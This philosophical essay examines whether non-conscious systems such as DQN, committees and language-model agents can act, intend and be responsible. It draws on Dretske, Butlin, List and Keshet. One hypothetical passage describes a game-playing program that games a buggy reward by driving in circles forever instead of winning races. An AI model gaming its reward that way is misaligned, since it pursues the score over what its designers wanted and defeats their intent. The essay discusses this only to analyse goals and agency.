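Alfred Mele describes a designer with even more foresight, the goddess Diana, who assembles a zygote in a woman called Mary. Diana knows that in this deterministic world it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a particular act thirty years later. Ernie deliberates rationally, controls himself well and acts on his own judgement. Mele builds an argument on this case. The first premise is that Ernie isn't free or responsible because of how he was made, and the second is that normal people in a deterministic world don't differ from him in any way that matters.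 The conclusion is that they aren't free or responsible either. Mele is undecided about the first premise.

Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed* (2011), starts with an ordinary couple instead. John and Mary use contraception, it fails, and their son Ernie performs the same act at thirty. Fischer, who thinks people can be responsible in a deterministic world, sees no reason why Ernie's responsibility should depend on whether his parents wanted a child. He thinks it also wouldn't matter if they had conceived Ernie to bring about that very act, or if Diana took their place.

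Fischer admits that someone who starts from the Diana case can reason in the opposite direction and conclude that ordinary people aren't responsible either. He calls this a stalemate. McKenna (2014) takes a harder line in *Resisting the manipulation argument*, resisting the intuition that a radically manipulated person is neither free nor responsible.

The stalemate is about whether Ernie is responsible for his act, and he guides that act whichever side is right. Diana planned it, but she doesn't steer him when he performs it at thirty. You have even less control over your robot, which you built to make its own plans because you couldn't foresee what it would face. Anyone who thinks that Ernie acts and the robot doesn't must point to a difference other than design. Ernie's experiences are an obvious candidate, but then the objection is to the robot's lack of experience rather than to its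 having been made for a purpose.

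## A program that learns to play Atari games: goals acquired by learning

In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a program called DQN that learned to play Atari video games about as well as a human player. It received the pixels on the screen and the score, and it produced joystick moves. Nobody gave it instructions for playing any particular game. Stronger systems soon outperformed DQN, but DQN is simple enough to show where its goals came from.

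The sleeper's robot started with a goal its builder had installed, whereas DQN had to learn by trial and error which things on the screen were worth pursuing. If this kind of learning can give a state content that nobody assigned to it, even in a program that feels nothing, then premise 3 of the argument for "no" is false.

### The bird and the red pellets

Fred Dretske held that behaviour is action when thought governs it, and he used learning to explain what that means. Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at a pellet, likes the taste, and eventually pecks whenever its visual system is in that state. Butlin (2022) uses this example in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* to set out Dretske's three conditions for action.

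- An internal state correlates with something in the environment, such as red pellets.
- The system learns to produce a certain output, such as pecking, when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature of the environment.

Dretske says that once the bird has learned to peck selectively, the state represents red pellets. If a red bead later causes the same state, the bird is mistaken, whatever anyone thinks the state means. Experience is not among the conditions.

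The third condition is supposed to make the state's content relevant to the pecking. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske illustrates the idea with a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse has that effect. Similarly, events in the bird's nerves trigger each peck, but the correlation with red pellets explains why those events lead to pecking.

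Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, objects that the state acquires its content too late for that content to explain behaviour. On Dretske's theory, the state comes to represent red pellets only by coming to cause pecking, so the fact that it represents them can't explain why it causes pecking. The earlier correlation explains that instead. Ludwig also points out that if someone had existed for only five minutes, and so had no history of learning, we would still explain what they did by their reasons. These problems are serious for Dretske's account of how reasons cause behaviour, but less serious for his account of where content comes from, which is the part relevant to premise 3.

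The more pressing worry for premise 3 is how definite the content is. In *Building Belief*, Stich (1990) considers a rat that has learned to press a bar when a light comes on, because pressing it then delivers food. The rat's internal state indicates that the light is on, but also that a switch has closed and that pressing the bar will produce food. Stich can't tell which of these the state has the function of indicating, and a light differs from a meal much more than a cup differs from a collection of cup parts.

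### Why learning?

Daniel Dennett asked why the connection between state and behaviour has to come from learning, when evolution or a designer could produce the same one. A simple answer is that thermostats would otherwise count as agents. So would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, since it must have a state that correlates with the season. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying because it doesn't explain what is special about learning. He suggests that learning makes a system partly independent of what its designer knew, but mostly accepts Dretske's learning requirement so that he can examine the rest of the theory.

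The requirement excludes some animals too. If a newly hatched spider can walk without learning how, Dretske's theory implies that its walking is not an action. Frankfurt would disagree, and so would most people who saw the spider step over an obstacle.

Dretske did not think his theory allowed for intelligent machines. He argued in 1993 that intelligence must be a product of learning and that nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks five years earlier. DQN makes Dretske's position hard to maintain. Engineers built its learning procedure, but it played different games differently because of its training.

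*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) distinguishes acquiring a representational state from having a state that becomes representational. Engineers could build a machine with states that are "destined" to acquire particular contents. On this view, even if designers installed all of a machine's states, the contents of those states might still come from another source.

### A classifier and a player

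Butlin's main objection to Dretske's conditions is that they are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it assigned each picture a probability for every category, and a learning algorithm then adjusted the network to make the correct label more likely next time. AlexNet developed internal patterns that correlated with pandas, and training connected these patterns to the output "panda" because of that correlation. It therefore meets all three conditions, but it isn't trying to achieve anything by labelling pandas.

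According to Butlin, AlexNet is not sensitive to the consequences of its outputs. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and the feedback it receives concerns only that answer. DQN's moves, by contrast, change the screen it sees next. Its feedback shows only whether the score changed, not which move would have been correct. This type of training is called reinforcement learning, and the change in score is the reward.

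A poor-looking move can be necessary for a high score later, so DQN has to estimate more than the immediate reward. Let *Q(s, a)* be its estimate of the total future reward from making move *a* in situation *s*. After each move, the program adjusts this estimate in the direction of the temporal difference error:

R + γQ(s', a') − Q(s, a)

Here *R* is the reward the program has just received, *s'* is the new situation, and *a'* is the move with the highest estimate there. The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

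Imagine a game in which the player can take a coin or a key. The coin is worth 1 point and ends the game. The key is worth nothing, but it lets the player open a door on the next move, which earns 10 points and ends the game. Suppose that *γ* is 0.9, all estimates start at 0, and the program tries moves at random for the first three games. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it also corrects each estimate by the whole error, though real programs usually correct only a fraction of it.

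| Game | Move | Temporal difference error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the key | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Open the door | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Take the key | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| 3 | Take the coin | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 |

From then on, the program takes the key, because 9 is more than 1. The key earns no points itself, but value has passed back to it from the door.

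Butlin concludes that a system is an agent if and only if it has learned to select its outputs through a process that is sensitive to their consequences and works to increase reward over a whole stretch of interaction. He uses this to separate goals from functions. Hearts and parts of AlexNet have functions, but a goal belongs to a whole system, because the whole system plays the game from beginning to end. This partly answers the question Frankfurt left open of what makes guidance the agent's own rather than that of a mechanism inside it.

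The definition may be too strict in places. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent on Butlin's view, because pulling one lever doesn't change the choices it faces next. But a person who had learned only that would still seem to be acting when they pulled the lever.

### Searching ahead

DQN's estimate of 9 summarises what taking the key has led to, but it doesn't include the information that there is a door. Other programs learn a model of their environment, which predicts the situation and reward that each move will produce. They choose a move by working through possible sequences of moves and comparing the total rewards. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that search ahead in this way can do something one may reasonably call acting for reasons.

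The two kinds of program behave differently if somebody bricks up the door. In the next game, a program that learns only by the formula above takes the key, tries the door and gets nothing. Its estimate for opening the door falls to 0, but its estimate for taking the key is still 9, so it takes the key again in the following game. That estimate then falls to 0 too. A program with a model can record after one failure that the door no longer opens, work out that the key is useless, and take the coin in the following game.

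Both programs meet Butlin's conditions for minimal agency, but only the second uses a representation of the consequences when it chooses. One can explain its choice by saying that its model predicts the key will open the door, and if the choice turns out badly, one can identify which prediction was wrong. This also weakens Ludwig's complaint that Dretske explains actions by the distant past, because the program uses its model when it chooses.

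*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for agency than Butlin does, on which the essential property is the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions. By that standard, the program with the model might be an agent, but DQN probably would not be.

### Who chose the reward?

Engineers chose the score as DQN's reward. They also chose the discount factor, which affects what the program pursues. If the 10 points came 22 moves after the key instead of one move after it, the key would be worth about 0.98, and the program would prefer the coin. Don Berkich would say that any agency DQN has therefore derives from the engineers. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, make the milder claim that an action performed on somebody else's behalf is not fully autonomous because it conforms to that person's mental states.

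But the engineers did not decide that the key was worth having, and may not even have known that the game contained one. Birds did not choose to find certain pellets tasty, yet what they learn to do about pellets is still their own behaviour. Unlike the drinks machine in Panama, DQN would behave just as before if its users decided that the score was a penalty.

DQN's standard of success can also differ from its designers'. If a racing game had a bug that awarded points for driving in circles, a program might learn to circle forever. It would be doing badly by the standards of the engineers, who wanted it to win races, but well by the standard that shaped its behaviour. Unlike R2D3, which shot the substitute postman by following a rule Ted had given it, the racing program would have learned to circle without being given a rule about it.

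Another objection is that DQN may no longer be learning. Engineers often stop training when a program plays well enough and then run it with its estimates fixed. Butlin holds that such a program is still an agent, since its moves still result from the right kind of learning. This seems reasonable, because a person whose memory was too damaged to learn anything new could still act, for example by making tea.

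Relying on history also means distinguishing between programs that may behave identically. One could record DQN's moves and train a second network to copy them, in the way AlexNet was trained. The copy might respond to every screen exactly as DQN does, but Butlin says that only DQN acts, because the copy's training was never sensitive to what the moves led to. Yet if a ball bounces unexpectedly, both programs move the paddle to meet it, and they may do so by the same computation. If the source of a movement is whatever system guides it, it is hard to see how one program could be a source and the other not. A program's history may help determine what its states are about or what its moves are for, but whether it guides a movement depends on what it does at the time.

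### Owning the mechanism

Other philosophers use learning to explain what makes a process the agent's own. Briegel and Müller (2015), in *A Chance for Attributable Agency*, start from a dilemma. An agent seems to make no difference if earlier events determine everything it does, but its actions seem to be a matter of chance if they don't. They respond with a model called projective simulation, in which a program's memory is a network of short episodes. An input activates one episode, which activates another at random, and so on until one triggers an action. Rewards strengthen the connections that led to them, and the program can combine old episodes into ones that never happened.

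Each step is random, but the odds are "the concrete trace of the agent's history". Briegel and Müller conclude that the action belongs to the agent, and not just because observers find that description useful. The model doesn't assume consciousness. It also lets the agent's own history shape its odds, unlike O'Brien's computer, whose designer had fixed its odds of acting on a desire.

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, turns this into an explicit requirement that an agent own the mechanism leading to its action. He illustrates it with a simple version of the same model. An attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right and then moves, and the program has to move the same way to block it. At first, each response to an arrow has a weight of 1, so the program picks the right one half the time. Every success adds 1 to the weight of that response. The chance of a correct response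 to an arrow is 2/3 after one success with it and 10/11 after nine. Räz argues that the first moves are not the program's actions, because they depend only on the designers' settings and on chance, but that later moves are actions in a rudimentary sense.

Räz contrasts this program with one whose designers have wired in the right answers, which plays perfectly from the start but has nothing of its own. In one version of the game, the attacker reverses the meaning of the arrows after 250 rounds. The wired program is then wrong every time, whereas the learning program can recover. Räz admits that the designers still fix the learning rule and which connections exist. More flexible programs could change these too, but any learner, whether a child or a program, needs something in place before it can learn.

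Randomness seems to contribute less to ownership than Briegel and Müller suggest. They grant that the program would behave much the same if an ordinary computer generated its random numbers by a fixed rule, and its odds would record its history just as well. They still regard quantum indeterminism as key to genuine agency, according to *Can a quantum system have agency?* (Schmidtke, 2025), which describes their recent book on the model.

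A history of learning is also not enough for ownership. Mrs GP's anarchic hand presumably owed its skill at grasping to her own years of practice, but her other goals had no control over it. DQN has hardly any other goals that could conflict with its pursuit of points, because it trained on each game separately and lost the ability to play one when it trained on another. A program with several goals would be a better test of whether its guidance belongs to the whole system.

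### Does it depend on the frame?

It may be a mistake to look for the real source. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues extend the worry about boundaries raised by the sleeper's robot to the other conditions for agency: being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting to reach it. They argue that whether something meets each condition depends on a choice we could make differently.

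The boundary of a program like DQN could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers. Whether a part of the world counts as the source of an action depends on which variables one includes in a causal model. Goals are also hard to identify. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing exactly that. Any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything, because every move is then equally good. A program with fixed estimates responds differently to different screens but always in the same way to the same screen, and one can call that adaptive or not. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later work.

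The point about goals is strongest for somebody who can see only what a system does. DQN's engineers can also look at the code that supplies its reward and the corrections that produced its estimates, and can tell from these that it did not learn from a reward of zero. Abel and colleagues could answer that treating this history as decisive is one more choice. But that choice affects which statements about DQN's goals are true, not how DQN was trained, just as the definition of "fish" affects whether a whale counts as one but not whether it breathes air.

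The question of the source depends more on where one sets DQN's boundary. The reward comes from outside if DQN is only the network, but it is internal if DQN also includes the code that turns the score into a reward, as the pleasure of eating is internal to the bird. The objection that somebody else supplies the program's motivation therefore depends partly on where one sets the boundary.

Frame-dependence doesn't support the view that people are sources and machines only instruments, because one can redraw a person's boundary too. It also doesn't make every frame equally good. A description of the tea party that left out the drinker's nervous system couldn't explain why the hand slows near the rim of the cup. Similarly, a description that included the engineers and the score but not the program couldn't explain why the paddle moved left at that moment, since the engineers didn't know it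 would. Abel and colleagues mention explanatory power as one possible way to choose a frame. If that is right, the program is the source of that movement for much the same reason the drinker is the source of the reach.

### A goal without an intention

Butlin says that his account of goals isn't meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. DQN could therefore have a goal in his sense without having an intention in action. Its estimates look more like beliefs than intentions. When an estimate doesn't match what happens, the program corrects the estimate, as the detective in Anscombe's example should correct his list. Nothing in DQN resembles the shopper's list, which represents how things are supposed to turn out.

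Other designs do have states of this kind. The programs that Wilson and colleagues describe store their estimates of how things are separately from their preferences about what they will observe. Such a program can represent that the door is closed while preferring it open, and it selects actions to open it.

An intention must also bring about its own success, and DQN meets this requirement poorly. If a glitch awarded 10 points while the joystick was unplugged, the formula would credit whichever move the program had just selected. Over many games such accidents would tend to even out, and the moves that actually raised the score would get the highest estimates. But no state of the program represents the difference between causing an outcome and merely coinciding with it.

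A program that can model what would happen if it did or didn't move could represent that difference. If it selected a move because it would open the door, and tried another when the door stayed shut, it would have a state with most of the features Searle requires of an intention in action. Supporters of phenomenal intentionality would reply that nothing determines whether this state is about a door or a pattern of pixels. Dretske's followers can answer that learning determines this, but they first have to say which of the two the learning was about, the same question Stich asked about the rat.

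## A committee whose decisions differ from its members' views: intentions of groups

The three members of a housing co-operative's committee agree that they should replace the boiler if it is worn out and the co-operative can afford a new one, and not otherwise. Amir thinks both conditions hold. Beth thinks the boiler is worn out but a new one costs too much. Carl thinks there is enough money but the boiler will last for years.

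| | P: Is it worn out? | Q: Can we afford a new one? | Should we replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amir** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Beth** | Yes | No | No |
| **Carl** | No | Yes | No |
| **Votes for and against** | 2–1 | 2–1 | 1–2 |

Each condition gets a majority, but only Amir belongs to both majorities, so only he wants a new boiler. If the committee votes directly on replacing the boiler, it keeps the old one. If its rules require it to follow its votes on the two conditions, it orders a new one, although most members think it shouldn't.

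Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this pattern in courts with several judges. The reverse can also happen. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), by the philosopher Philip Pettit, describes a court that must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or the defendant was forced to confess. One judge accepts the first ground, another accepts the second, and the third accepts neither. So two of the three judges favour a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground for it.

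Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group that votes afresh on every question follows its members' current views but may contradict itself. To stay consistent, it may have to stick to its earlier answers and act against those views. The votes can be months apart, as when a political party's old commitments settle a new question. Pettit thinks groups with a purpose are under great pressure to choose consistency, since a party that kept contradicting itself would become a laughing-stock.

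### From votes to group agents

Pettit and Christian List built a theory of group agents on such cases. As List (2015) summarises in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, they define an agent as a system with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on both. A group agent is any group that meets this definition. The people who happen to be in a supermarket don't meet it, but a well-organised company or court can. Two people carrying a piano downstairs act together without forming a group agent, because their own intentions are enough to explain what they do.

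One argument that groups are literally agents comes from social science. Economists successfully predict what firms do by treating each firm as an agent with goals, and List thinks that, unless we find reasons not to, we should accept that the things our best theories describe exist. But Roth (2014) points out in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own* that this argument is only as strong as the theories it relies on. Some social scientists explain the same events by the choices of individuals, whereas a well-established theory in physics may have no serious rival.

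The discursive dilemma is a reply to a simpler objection, that "the committee intends to replace the boiler" is just shorthand for "most members intend to". In an example Roth adapts from Pettit, three colleagues are deciding whether to take the train from the airport in Chicago. They agree to take it only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each thinks it fails a different test, so it passes every test by two votes to one. If they stick to those votes, the group intends to take the train even though none of them does.

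The group's decision still depends on its members, though less directly. Two committees whose members held identical opinions could reach opposite decisions under different rules, but somebody has to follow the rules. Roth argues that if each member intends to abide by the result, the gap between the group and its members narrows, and their intentions may explain everything the group does. This weakens the case for a separate group mind but doesn't refute it, since neurons may also explain everything a person does. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of the dilemma and finds no such gap between groups' attitudes and their members'. It concludes that the dilemma is relevant to how people should design institutions, not to whether group minds exist.

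The voting example therefore disproves the shorthand view but doesn't establish that the committee has an intention, because a spreadsheet could combine the same votes by the same rule. There is stronger evidence of an intention if the committee then acts on the decision, for example by cancelling the old boiler's service contract and turning down a request to spend the money on paint. Pettit also requires this kind of constancy over time.

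### A company that makes chemicals

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, describe such steering in Acme, an imaginary chemical manufacturer. Acme is committed to making a profit and to being environmentally responsible. It takes the view that new products are a good way to increase profit, so it plans a line of steel additives. Acme might weaken its environmental commitment if making the additives cleanly proved very expensive, or start to advertise the clean version if it sold well.

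Björnsson and Hess call Acme's commitments "rationally equivalent" to beliefs, desires and intentions, meaning that they have whatever features of those states are needed for rational action. They think the commitments belong to Acme because the directors base their votes on them rather than on their own preferences. So a director who loves rivers may vote for a plan that pollutes one. A whole board of environmentalists might even do so without knowing it, if junior staff had dropped the cleaner options before the board met.

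One might object that the members control Acme. Björnsson and Hess reply that brain events influence everything a person does, but the person stays in control as long as their own commitments shape those events. Unlike Mrs GP's anarchic hand, Acme's plan for steel additives also responds to the company's other commitments and to news about costs.

Björnsson and Hess see no need for felt experience in any of this. Experience may help a person combine information from many sources, but a company can do that by circulating reports. This is plausible for the company as a whole. But the people who write and read the reports are conscious, so the example leaves open whether their experience helps combine the information.

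### What it is like to be a committee

List distinguishes awareness from experience, roughly as this report distinguishes access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. He thinks groups can literally have awareness, though this leaves open whether they have experience. On his view, the FBI can be aware of a fact in an investigation, and a university that closes for the holidays can "wake up" when a scandal breaks.

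His answer relies on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed with others. It holds that a system is more conscious the more its parts depend on one another, and it measures this dependence with a quantity called Φ. List uses a simplified version. Divide a system's parts into two sets, A and B. Let EI(B→A) be the uncertainty, in bits, about A's next state when one knows A's present state but sets B at random. If A doesn't depend on B, this is zero. The total dependence is

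EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

Φ is this total for the division with the smallest total after adjusting for the sizes of the two sets. In a system of two on-off switches, each term is 1 bit and Φ is 2 bits if each switch always copies the other's last position, while Φ is 0 if each switch only reverses its own position.

Φ is hard to calculate for a company, but List gives reasons to expect it to be low. Departments depend more on what happens inside them than on one another. If half of a board began acting at random, the other half would still behave in a fairly orderly way. Most of the information processing in a group happens inside its members' heads. He concludes that groups have very little consciousness, if any.

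A system with very little experience is still conscious, so List needs a further part of the theory, the exclusion postulate, to show that a committee is not. According to this postulate, when one system contains another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. A person's brain presumably has a higher Φ than any committee the person sits on, so the committee has no experience.

The theory is controversial, and so is List's use of it. Eric Schwitzgebel, who rejects the exclusion postulate, argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that groups could in principle have the integration that consciousness may require. List accepts this for groups in science fiction. His conclusion about actual groups fits what most people seem to think. In a study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, participants were much more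 willing to say that groups have intentions than that they have feelings.

If List and Pettit are right that the committee intends to replace the boiler, and List is right that it has no conscious experience, then a non-conscious system has an intention. Anyone who accepts this must give up premise 3 of the argument for "no" if the committee's intention has content of its own, and premise 2 if its content is borrowed.

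### Intentions in individual heads

John Searle would deny that the committee has an intention. In a 1990 paper, he accepted that collective intentions exist and don't reduce to what each person intends alone. When it starts to rain, picnickers may all run to the same shelter, each for their own sake. If dancers made the same movements as part of a performance, each dancer would intend something of the form "we are doing this". But Searle places that intention in each dancer's mind, and a dancer could have it even if the others were not co-operating. Zaibert (2003) reports in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality* that Searle thinks one can accept all this without believing in "a collective consciousness, or something equally implausible".

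On this view, Beth may leave the meeting thinking "we are replacing the boiler", but the committee has no intention of its own. The train example seems to count against Searle, because the group has settled on the train before anybody intends to take it. Pettit says that the members' intentions come later, as effects of the group's. Searle could reply that until someone draws the conclusion, there are only recorded votes and a rule, and that the record has meaning only as words on a page do. That seems right about the first few seconds after the vote, but less convincing about a policy that has guided a company for twenty years, although Searle could say that the employees' intentions guide the company.

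Zaibert argues that collective intentions don't fit Searle's own theory, which sharply distinguishes intentions from wishes. A person can wish for a sunny day but can intend only what they think they can bring about. Beth's "we are replacing the boiler" is hard to fit with this, because most of the work depends on other people's intentions. This is a problem for the view that collective intentions exist in individual minds, but it doesn't show that committees have them.

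The worry about borrowed content is more serious. Suppose the building has two boilers and the minutes record only "replace the boiler". If the members all meant the one in the east wing, the decision is about that one. The drinks machine in Panama also depended on people for its content, but those people were its users, whereas the committee's interpreters are its own members. That makes the committee less like a tool, but it doesn't give it original intentionality, because its content still depends on somebody's interpretation. Raimo Tuomela, whom List quotes, likewise holds that group agents have only derived intentionality.

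Baddorf (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, denies that groups have minds. He follows Terence Horgan and Uriah Kriegel, who think of a mind as a core of conscious states together with the unconscious states suitably connected to it. A company has no such core of its own. Its members do, but Baddorf argues that whatever is connected to their experiences belongs to their minds. For example, a shared office calendar might be part of several employees' memories without the office itself having a memory.

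Baddorf allows that a company's states are about things, in a derived way, because an ideal interpreter would find it useful to treat them so. He also allows that a company can make good and bad decisions. But he denies that it can be accountable, in the sense of being a proper target for the anger of those it has wronged. The purpose of such anger is to make the offender feel something of what the victim felt, and a company can't feel anything. He also thinks that accountability can't depend on how useful it is to interpret something in a certain way. On his view, a company could still act without being accountable. Seumas Miller went further in *Against Collective Agency* (2002), denying that groups have intentional states at all.

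### When an employee signs

Suppose the committee tells Dana, the co-operative's manager, to sign a contract for the new boiler. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, would call Dana a proxy, someone whose act counts as somebody else doing something. When a company's lawyers file bankruptcy papers, for example, the company files for bankruptcy. But having an act count as one's own under a rule is different from guiding it. Dana guides the pen and corrects it if it slips, so the intention in action that moves her hand is hers.

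The committee's decision looks more like a prior intention, but Roth sees a difficulty even there. If you decide on Tuesday to go cycling on Saturday, on Saturday you normally just go, because you have already settled the matter. Pettit says it is up to individuals whether to act in the group's name. If that is right, Dana still has to decide whether to sign, so the committee hasn't settled the matter.

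The committee could reasonably predict that Dana or somebody else will sign. Roth thinks prediction isn't enough. Suppose a group decides to ask a department head to reconsider a hiring decision, and the person chosen to do this forgets. The group seems to have failed to do what it intended, not just to have made a bad forecast. Roth suggests instead that Dana can act directly on the committee's intention, treating the question as settled as she would if she had made the decision herself yesterday. He only sketches this idea, and says he is not yet convinced that groups have minds.

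If Roth's suggestion works, the chain Searle describes runs through two systems. The committee's prior intention causes an intention in action in Dana, which moves her hand. Dana, the conscious person, is then the tool under the definition of tool use, because the committee sets the goal and she carries it out. She is also the source of the signature, as the nurse with the poisoned syringe was the source of the injection.

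Groups may have intentions in action as well as prior intentions. Replacing a boiler may take three months. If the committee meets every week, dismisses a plumber who doesn't turn up and orders a missing part, it is correcting the work as it goes on. Frankfurt would recognise this as guidance. On McDowell's view, the committee's prior intention could itself become an intention in action once the work begins. Searle would object that every correction depends on what goes on in somebody's mind. But the committee might dismiss the plumber even though most members opposed doing so, in which case no single member's plan explains how the work proceeds.

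The answer therefore depends on the action. Dana is the source of the pen's movement, while the committee is a plausible source of the boiler's replacement, provided that it really has intentions. A committee that passed a resolution and never met again would have at most a prior intention, like Ted after he finished building R2D3.

### A committee with nobody in it

Semler doesn't base her case for non-conscious moral agents on companies. She notes that a company has conscious members, so someone who thinks agency requires consciousness can attribute the group's agency to its members' consciousness.

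At most, then, the committee is an example of a system that has intentions without having experiences of its own, though its members do have experiences. A defender of premise 3 could revise it to say that original intentionality needs consciousness somewhere in the system. The revised premise would allow the committee to have intentions and still exclude Semler's robot.

Suppose robots without experience replace Amir, Beth, Carl and finally Dana, and vote, keep minutes and sign contracts exactly as the people did. By List's definition of an agent, the committee keeps its intentions, because it works as it did before. But this conclusion comes from the definition, which one could have applied to a single robot without mentioning committees. Someone who thinks the members supplied the meaning will say that the minutes stopped being about a boiler when the last member who understood them left,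 unless the residents still read them. List's evidence that the committee has no experience may no longer apply either, because the exclusion postulate ruled out experience on the grounds that the members were more highly integrated than the committee, and the robots might not be.

A stricter account of group agency makes the committee example even less useful for deciding whether robots can have intentions. According to *Five elements of group agency* (2023), the members of a group agent must intentionally go along with those who speak for it, even if they don't always do so voluntarily. A committee of robots could meet this condition only if each robot could itself have intentions.

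## A language model that plans and acts

A theatre's website sometimes charges customers twice for the same ticket. The manager describes the problem to an AI agent, which is a language model that can operate software, and goes home. The model reads the site's code and splits the job into steps: reproduce the double charge, find the cause, repair it, and check that nothing else has broken. Its first repair makes one of the tests fail, so it undoes the change, reads the error message and tries something else. By morning, the site has stopped double-charging customers.

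Agents can now handle long jobs of this kind. The manager chose the goal, but the model made the plan and corrected the errors. Chai and Railton point out that agency doesn't require goals to come from outside, since people and animals revise even their final goals. The theatre's agent may never revise its final goals, but an assistant who collects a parcel for her employer doesn't have to revise hers to be the source of what she does on the way.

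Nobody has settled whether language models have experiences. If the theatre's agent has them, it is not a test of whether a non-conscious system could act, so we will assume that it doesn't.

### Sampling and choosing

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Keshet argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) that such a system can't be morally responsible for what it produces.

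1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that commits itself to what it does and can answer for it.
2. Such commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take actions as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind is what free will amounts to, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take actions as their own.
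5. So language models are not morally responsible.

Searle uses "intrinsic" to mean "original". Keshet contrasts a woman who has made a promise with a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature. The woman can recognise that she has failed to keep her promise, and can stand by it or take it back. The thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means nothing to it.

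Most of the argument rests on step 4. Keshet says that training teaches a model statistical patterns in human text, not what the text means. Following Stevan Harnad, he adds that symbols defined only by other symbols get their meaning from whoever interprets them. He also finds no unified point of view from which a model could endorse or disown its output. Random sampling can't supply one, because making an outcome hard to predict doesn't make it anyone's own. Some models write out their reasoning before answering, and may compare several answers and pick the most consistent, but Keshet denies that this amounts to recognising reasons as reasons.

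He is right about randomness, but it may play only a small part. Entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, measures how uncertain the next token is, where each *p* is the probability of one possible token. It is 0 if one token is certain and about 0.69 if two are equally likely. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports a median entropy of 0.02 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an older open model from Meta, when it was writing its own replies. Sampling therefore usually had little effect on which token came next. If a plan to repair the payment code makes one next step nearly certain, sampling matters about as much as a slight tremor in the drinker's hand. The harder problem is what the probabilities depend on.

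Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. A model first learns to predict human text, but developers then train it on replies they have selected, for example because people preferred them, and often use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems. Keshet could say that this only changes the statistics, but DQN's training only changed its estimates, and that was enough for Butlin to say that DQN had a goal.

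The point about symbols is less convincing for an agent than for a chatbot. When the repair fails a test, the failure is an event in the program the model is working on, even though the model learns of it through more text. Keshet cites evidence that image-processing models rely on text and neglect the images. An agent that neglected its test results in the same way would probably not have finished the repair.

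Even if every step holds, the conclusion is only about responsibility, and toddlers and cats act without being able to answer for what they do. The threat to the claim that the theatre's agent acts comes from the demand for intrinsic intentionality, a requirement found in both Keshet and premise 2 of the argument for "no".

### What the best explanation requires

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks a system has free will if it acts on beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through those beliefs and goals. He judges whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour has to assume that it does.

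Dennett sometimes wrote as if being an agent just meant being usefully predictable as one. List thinks this makes agency too dependent on the observer. If explaining a system as an agent succeeds, he takes that as evidence that it is one, just as physicists' need for gravity in their explanations is evidence that gravity exists.

Anyone who explains why the model rewrote the payment code instead of the ticket page assumes that it could have done either. List argues that this can be true even if the computer running the model is deterministic, because what is possible depends on the level of description. The same beliefs and goals are compatible with many detailed states of the hardware, and those states may lead to different actions. So a description of the model's beliefs and goals can leave its next step open even if the state of every circuit determines it. List therefore agrees with Keshet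 that freedom doesn't come from random draws.

Suppose that the model has a state that represents the payment code as the thing to repair. This state controls the editing if the model would not have edited that code without it, and would still have edited the code in similar circumstances with it. A particular pattern of electrical activity usually does not meet the first condition, because without it a slightly different pattern would have led to the same edit.

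It is still an open question whether language models have beliefs at all. Critics have called them "stochastic parrots", and the models' answers can change with the wording of a question. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who think whether models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter". A system trained only to predict text might develop beliefs because representing the world accurately helps it predict. In one study List mentions, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found individual units inside language models that tracked places and dates. This is evidence that the models represent these things, but a system can represent a place without wanting to go there.

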